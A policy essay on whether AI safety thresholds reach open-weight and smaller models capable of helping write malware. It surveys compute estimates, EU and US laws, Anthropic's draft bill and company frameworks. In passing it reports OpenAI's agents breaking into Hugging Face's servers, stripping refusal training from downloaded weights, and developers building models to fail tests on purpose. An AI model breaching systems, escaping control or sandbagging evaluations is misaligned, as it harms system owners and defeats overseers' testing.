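# Safety thresholds for AI models below the frontier: the case of malware

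## What safety thresholds are and which models fall below the frontier

In AI governance, a safety threshold is a point beyond which a model's developer takes on duties, such as testing the model further, protecting it better against misuse, or delaying or restricting its release. Most thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether thresholds should also cover weaker models. Malware is a good case for examining this disagreement because attackers already have weaker models.

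Under the safety policies that the leading companies have published, a developer tests its most capable model for usefulness in cyberattacks before releasing it, and holds it back if the results are bad enough. Someone who wants to break into computers does not need that model. They can download a weaker one and run it out of everyone's sight, and quite possibly no rule obliged anyone to test it first. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported a finding by the security company CrowdStrike: hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, against organisations in 14 countries. (A count of countries does not tell anyone how much of the work the model did.)

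Developers may test their models even when they are not obliged to. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the model to do two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was voluntary, and another developer could choose differently.

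### Models, weights and malware

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on large quantities of writing and computer code until it can produce plausible prose and working programs. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation, and an agent is one with tools that let it run commands as well as suggest them. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of values that represent the model's knowledge. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

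Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce those numbers, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it at six operations per parameter per token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its marker of systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times as much.

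Whether outsiders can get a model's weights matters at least as much as how many weights it has. A closed-weight model stays on servers that its developer controls or licenses, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. (Open-source is a separate property that concerns the code, and a model can have either one without the other.) According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, users of open weights can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing, but the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair weaknesses or withdraw the model.

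Those powers make up most of what the field calls safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. Safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, account bans, and training the model to refuse harmful requests. Only the refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or extort money from computer users. Examples include ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, and programs that record keystrokes. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in existing software, usually to gain access to a system. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day. Much of the recent test evidence about AI and hacking concerns exploits. This evidence is relevant to malware because an attack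 often needs both, but a good score on one does not show that a model is skilled at the other.

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a harmful task with a search engine, and 50 of 100 similar novices complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Now suppose 48 of 100 would have completed it with an older model that has been free to download for a year. The new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond tools already available, is then 2 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, and people who quote one against the other often don't notice this.

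### The line, the test and the consequence

Every safety threshold has a limit, a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence if it has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published policies, nine of which define their thresholds by capability. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while still in development.

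Developers and lawmakers can draw the line in several currencies, which the industry's own association compares in Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026):

- A compute threshold counts training operations. It is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always bring more danger.
- A capability threshold describes something the model can do or help a person do. It tracks danger better and is harder to test.
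- A risk threshold states an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. That is what everyone actually cares about, and nobody can estimate it reliably.
- An outcome threshold names a particular disaster and asks how far the model would help bring it about. The difficulty is writing scenarios that are both realistic and complete.

The Forum suggests combining them, with compute as a first sieve and then a comparison against a reference model.

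Each part can fail separately. A well-placed line does nothing if the test fails to detect the ability. A consequence that makes sense for a closed model may not work for an open one, because a developer cannot add monitoring to copies already on other people's machines.

### Two groups below the frontier

"Below the frontier" covers at least two kinds of open-weight model that have little in common apart from the label. (It also covers older and cheaper closed models, but there the developer keeps its controls.)

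Small models run on consumer hardware. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, sets the limit for small models at 30 billion parameters. This is sensible because a model of that size can fit on a good laptop, where only the owner sees what it does. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 60 gigabytes of memory, but quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and some loss of quality, can reduce this to 15 gigabytes at 4 bits.

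Puri gives two reasons to worry about these models. He took benchmark scores for more than 5,000 downloadable models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen sharply, about tenfold in a year at one score level. He also estimated the computing power an attacker would need to rerun a set of historical disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns with small models. He concluded that ten data-centre chips of an old type, which sell for a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would provide more than his upper estimate for every campaign. He did not include writing malware, which tolerates fewer errors. A clumsy phishing message may still fool someone, but a program with a serious bug doesn't run. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown models of this size to be good enough even for the campaigns he simulated. So the paper establishes that hardware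 is no obstacle but leaves open whether small models can write malware well.

Near-frontier open-weight models are large systems such as GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their abilities are much less in doubt. AISI found that GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of a few months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached the same conclusion in its own tests, and later found that Kimi K3 did even better at developing exploits.

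Openly available models remain below the frontier, though how far below depends on the test. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations. The scenarios differed, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by more on long attacks than on short tasks.

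Most people cannot run such a model at home, but they can rent it. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models in its comparison. A hosting company could notice misuse, but an attacker who can afford their own servers avoids that risk.

These larger models may become harder to get. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of certain kinds of attack. These measures don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

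### A frontier with a date on it

A model can fall below the frontier because other models overtake it, while its abilities and any danger they pose stay the same.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected defenders, because the model could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test built from flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in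 the comparison. Even so, a below-frontier model in autumn 2026 could come close, on at least one relevant measure, to a model that a leading developer had thought too risky for general release that spring.

A rule can keep its threshold from rising with the leading models by defining the frontier as of a fixed date. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers some way behind the leaders, lets them rely on cheap tests as long as their models stay behind the general capabilities of a dated frontier, for example that "of early 2024". However, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, probably including many that do no harm.

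A model crossing an old safety threshold does not prove that the danger was real, either. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of the disaster that some people had predicted for an open Mythos. He was writing after a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures in October had made him nervous about his earlier view that the world would have been "fine" with one. He now expects an expensive period of adjustment, but still thinks "acceleration" is a better word than catastrophe. I think a month or two is too short to settle much either way.

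### Scope, severity and baseline

Critics often say that frontier rules miss the harm weaker models do. This criticism includes three separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A scope gap exists when a rule does not apply to a model at all. One can check for a gap by reading what the rule covers, how much compute the model took, who developed it and when. Puri notes that every model he considered falls below the AI Act's compute threshold. A scope gap can exist without any attack having happened, so finding one does not show that anyone is worse off.

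A rule can apply to a model and still cover only catastrophic harm, which leaves a severity gap. Company frameworks address what the Frontier Model Forum calls "high-severity or extreme risks", and California's law covers catastrophic risk. A gang that steals the passwords of a few hundred people does damage that falls outside these definitions. There are exceptions, such as Cohere's framework, which lists malware by name. Small crimes add up. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, though that total includes scams carried out without AI. Showing that the severity gap matters requires records of incidents and losses, and a way to tell what the models contributed. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one attacker. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* argues that in biology, if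 the only thresholds are high ones, a developer can acknowledge serious evidence below them and change too little in response.

Thresholds also differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift. Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, counts uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include last year's open-weight models, each release is compared only with its predecessor, and a series of releases can give attackers a lot of help without any one of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, compares against the tools of 2021. But there is also a serious argument for a moving baseline. If an equally useful model is already on thousands of hard drives, restricting the new one inconveniences honest users and stops almost no attackers. Deciding between the two requires experiments that measure the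 same task against more than one baseline.

More than one of these gaps can also exempt the same model. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model helps beginners write password stealers. If lawmakers extend a rule to small models, the model still passes because the harm is not catastrophic. If they also lower the severity threshold, it still passes because an older model helps just as much.

### The main positions

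Some people would extend safety thresholds to models below the frontier. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, gives the reason: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

Others would keep the strictest duties at the frontier because they expect the worst outcomes to come from systems far more powerful than today's. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* gives much of the reasoning for this view. It argues that such systems will probably cause most AI-related deaths, and that open-weight models may reduce that risk by helping safety research and raising public awareness. But it also guesses that, in the nearer term, openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a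 small chance of a pandemic.

A third group wants capability tests instead of compute thresholds. Puri leans toward this view because he found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation engine, uses more computing than any of his simulated campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop that work too. His comparison applies better to hardware controls than to training-compute thresholds, which measure the computing used to train a model, not what people later do with it. He admits that tests go out of date and that a dishonest developer can build a model to fail them on purpose.

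The remaining position is to accept that capable models will spread and rely on defence by making sure that defenders have them too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, took this position in a July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights. CBS News gives a supporting example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose servers were broken into by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on closed ones had blocked their analysis as a suspected attack. Puri objects that many organisations lack the money and staff to put such defences in place, even where the technology favours the defender.

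## Checking whether a law reaches the model

It is easier to check whether a law applies to a model than how much harm the model does, because most AI safety laws start with a threshold for training compute. To check, one estimates how much compute the developer used to train the model and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the model is below it, one then checks whether the law could cover the model another way, such as through an official's power to designate it or a clause about copies of a larger model.

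### Estimating training compute

The formula for the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of arithmetic, mainly for comparing tokens with one another, which grow with the length of the text.

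Take Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model that Alibaba released in November 2024 and that at least one piece of malware has since used. Alibaba puts its size at about 32.5 billion parameters. The company first trained a general model on 18 trillion tokens and then continued on another 5.5 trillion, mostly code, for a total of 23.5 trillion:

C ≈ 6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (2.35 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

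That is under half of the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and about a twentieth of California's 10²⁶. (Counting only the second stage of training, an easy mistake with specialised models, would give 1.1 × 10²⁴.)

Both inputs are Alibaba's own figures, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. A model of this size would have needed about 51 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, more than twice what Alibaba reported, and over 500 trillion to reach California's. If an estimate is within a factor of two of a threshold, the formula can't show whether the model crosses it, and someone has to see the developer's records.

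A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should count only the parameters active on each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than for the much smaller Qwen model. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put V3 far over the European line.

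A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. At the rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies that they ran at about 35% of capacity. That is ordinary for a large training run, so the two methods are consistent.

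Some rules also depend on the cost of training. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $1.4 million. At that rate, the Qwen model would cost about $6 million to train, a model at the European threshold $14 million, and one at California's $140 million. These are rough figures for the computing alone, without staff or failed experiments.

Distillation is harder to capture with a compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with relatively little compute. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the total, but this adds little. If a larger model with 100 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, it would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP.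 That would raise the Qwen model's total by about 4%, however much the smaller model learned from the text.

### The legal lines

| Rule | Compute line | Test of the developer's size | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health and safety | Biden issued it in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
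| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption; the Commission can designate models below it | None | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Model duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | None apart from training cost | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from listed causes | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
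| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations; check the final text for distilled models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California's SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
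| Illinois SB 315 | Check the enacted text | Only the largest developers | Check the enacted text | The legislature passed it in 2026 |
| Draft federal bill from Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Check the draft; the June framework behind it had one | For blocking a model: over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | In circulation since autumn 2026 |

The Qwen model falls below every compute figure in the table except the executive order's special line for biology, which doesn't concern it.

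The American 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their safety tests and their protection of model weights to the government. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was much wider than its compute threshold. It included models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A 32-billion-parameter coding model could conceivably have met that definition. But the reporting duty used the compute threshold until the Commerce Department replaced it, and Trump revoked the order before the department did so.

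In 2025, a bipartisan Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal revived the same threshold. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Because the threshold would be so hard to change, it would probably stay the same while training methods improved, and more capable models would fall below it.

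### Europe's other routes

The AI Act's threshold is more flexible. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above that threshold can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

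Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The list also includes the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

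So a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still face systemic-risk duties in Europe if the Commission designates it. That is unlikely for a weak model, because the Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A near-frontier open-weight model with excellent hacking scores is a plausible candidate. The Qwen model's abilities make it a poor candidate, so the case for designating it would have to rest on how many people use it.

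A model without systemic risk still has some duties under Article 53. Its developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of the documentation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP as the rough starting point for a general-purpose model, and the Qwen model passes that easily. But none of these duties requires anyone to test whether it can write malware. (Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

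Under the same guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Qwen model, that threshold is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A criminal who fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of malicious code would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one part in 70,000 of the threshold. The guidelines deal with companies that build substantially new models from old ones, and they don't address tampering that takes so little compute.

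### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other requirements, including incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, and notes that the law's supporters wanted to spare smaller providers.

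A developer's revenue cannot bring a model below the law's compute line into scope. Alibaba earns many times $500 million a year, but it has no duties under the law for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B because that model is below the line. If Alibaba trains another model above the line, it will have duties for that one.

SB 53 is of limited use against malware, even for the models it covers, because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a person write ransomware, which the person then checks and deploys, fits neither description well. The statute therefore treats help with hacking differently from help with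 weapons, and lowering the compute threshold to include small coding models would not change that.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, could reach some smaller models. It covered models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, and also models distilled from them if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's outputs. At the rough prices above, a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would cost just enough to qualify if its teacher was a covered model.

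Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments rebuilt it around California's definitions. Whether it covers a distilled model therefore depends on the amended definition of "frontier model", and summaries written before the amendments are out of date. If the distillation clause survives, the act can cover a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the hard part will be proving where the model's training data came from. Otherwise, New York's compute threshold works much like California's.

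According to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, from the newsletter Transformer, Illinois's SB 315 applies "only to the very largest AI developers". The newsletter says the bill has the transparency duties of the California and New York laws and adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Governor JB Pritzker had said he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which Transformer takes as a sign that they did not expect it to burden them much.

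### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold.

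The bill also applied to any "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned below certain limits. The original developer had to take reasonable care over the harm that these derivatives might cause. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and that person became its developer.

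This was serious for companies that publish weights, because they can't supervise what strangers do with them. It didn't apply to derivatives of small models, because a derivative was covered only if the original model was. A fine-tuned copy of a 32-billion-parameter model would therefore not have been covered.

SB 1047 was broader than SB 53 on malware in one respect, because it covered attacks by people who followed a model's "precise instructions" as well as attacks the model conducted itself. Its critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A gang that stole from ordinary businesses and households would not have counted.

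Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote in his veto message. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

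Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions. His reply addresses the veto's practical effect more than its reasoning. A supporter of the bill could answer the reasoning by saying that if small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover some small models too, whereas the veto left both uncovered. The state agency's power to revise the compute threshold would also have helped, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so the bill would still not have covered cheap models. Newsom had therefore found a real gap in the bill, though his message only forecast that equally dangerous small models "may emerge" and gave no evidence that they already existed.

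His next decision makes the argument harder to take at face value. In June 2025, a working group he had convened after the veto reported that compute was the most attractive of the cost-based measures but worked best in combination with others. Three months later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and adds a revenue test. It has no special route for covering small specialised models, so the gap he described in 2024 remains. However, SB 53 imposes lighter duties, and a governor may reasonably accept a narrow scope for these when he would refuse it for heavy ones.

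SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

### The draft federal bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, publish findings and let independent evaluators examine them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

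The draft has two thresholds, but much of the coverage concerned only one. One threshold determines which models count as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) puts it at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other determines when a judge could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. A model could therefore exceed the compute threshold and need testing while falling far short of the risk required to block it.

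Critics from the safety side objected to the blocking threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that it left out AI-powered fraud. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, who also objected that the department would have to explain why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, and acknowledged that someone who distrusted the executive branch might want a weaker shutdown power.

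Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the draft bill translated the company's own framework into legislative language. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that the harm threshold came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". thezvi objected that July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met the threshold. That is a fair criticism of the bill's blocking power but not of its reporting duties, since Cimino noted that developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

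David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made the opposite objection to the draft. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced on 17 October, he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he said that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a safety law could end up protecting them from competitors.

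His arithmetic about compute is sound. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. A well-funded startup can afford that, and more startups will be able to as chips get cheaper.

Whether the startups would then have duties depends on a second test. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the draft bill has the same test, a startup with one $14 million model is exempt, and Sacks's objection applies only to companies that have grown large. If the drafters dropped the test, he is right about the bill. Baker Botts attributes the test to the framework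 and refers only to "covered developers" when discussing the bill, so settling the question requires reading the draft's definition of that term.

A size test would exempt a small company whether its model was harmless or very good at writing malware. Neither side dwelt on this drawback.

Cimino listed four criticisms in his reply, none of them about the compute line. The closest thing to an answer from Anthropic dates from October 2025, when Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to use rules against competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The legal site Lawfare also found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly asked lawmakers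 to spare companies that do not work at the frontier. Both sides say they want startups left alone, but they disagree over whether this text would do that. Sacks also objects to more than the compute line. In September, before the draft leaked, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

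### Amodei's outline of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published six weeks after the leak, gives what Amodei calls an early outline of frontier AI legislation. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on models that help to build their successors, and a general pacing of the frontier. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) had described the October draft as relying on a fixed damage figure. The outline relies more on capabilities. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

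The outline is less definite about scope than the draft. InfoCom says the mandatory tests apply to the most advanced models, and the risk assessments cover a company's internal training and use as well as release to others. Neither InfoCom nor Common Dreams (2026) gives a compute figure or a revenue test when setting out the five elements. EconoTimes presents Sacks's remarks about 10²⁵ as a response to Amodei's appeal, but that number comes from the October draft.

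Capability thresholds could in principle cover a cheap model that falls below a compute threshold. Whether they did would depend on where lawmakers set them and whether the law applied only to frontier developers, as Amodei's wording suggests it would. His outline affects smaller models more directly through its call for stricter measures against distillation, which would make it harder for other developers to copy frontier abilities into cheaper models. Those measures would not affect models that people can already download.

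A federal law could change which state laws apply to a model. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, including parts of California's. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. Anthropic had already written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework. If a federal law with a high threshold replaced the state laws, a model that New York covered as a distilled copy, for instance, might no longer be covered.

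Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with every safety rule. Sacks, who disagrees with him on most other points, relies on liability too, and told the leading companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability has no compute threshold, so in principle it covers models of any size. In practice, a victim of malware would have to identify the model that helped write it, show that the developer had been careless, and bring that developer before a court. Each step would be difficult with an open-weight model from abroad.

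Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build other AI systems. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the definitions of a covered model and a covered developer could change again before any bill reaches a vote.

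## Checking whether a developer's own framework reaches the model

A model that no law covers may still fall under its developer's own policy. Most large American developers publish such a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, and most of these frameworks use capability thresholds instead of compute thresholds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's and Europe's laws, so it covers only the models those laws define. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, which don't depend on compute, so a small model outside the law could still fall under it if the model were good enough at hacking.

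To check a model against a framework, one finds out who developed the model, gets the current version of that company's framework, and looks up which models the company has to test, what the cyber threshold is, how severe the harm must be, and whether the model's help must be new.

Finding the current version of a framework takes some care. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest cyber level. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is easy to miss because the company issued it in April 2026 without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

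The table gives the decisive wording. The entries for Anthropic and Meta, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, come from the versions in force in January 2026, which the Frontier Model Forum and METR compared, so anyone relying on these entries should check the current documents.

| Developer | Models it must test | Cyber threshold | Severity | Must the help be new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold it has not yet dealt with | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage | Yes, "net new" compared with tools such as those of 2021 |
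| Google DeepMind | Each "new frontier AI model" before its first external release; it "may" screen others | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | "Severe scale", with no figure | It must add expected harm |
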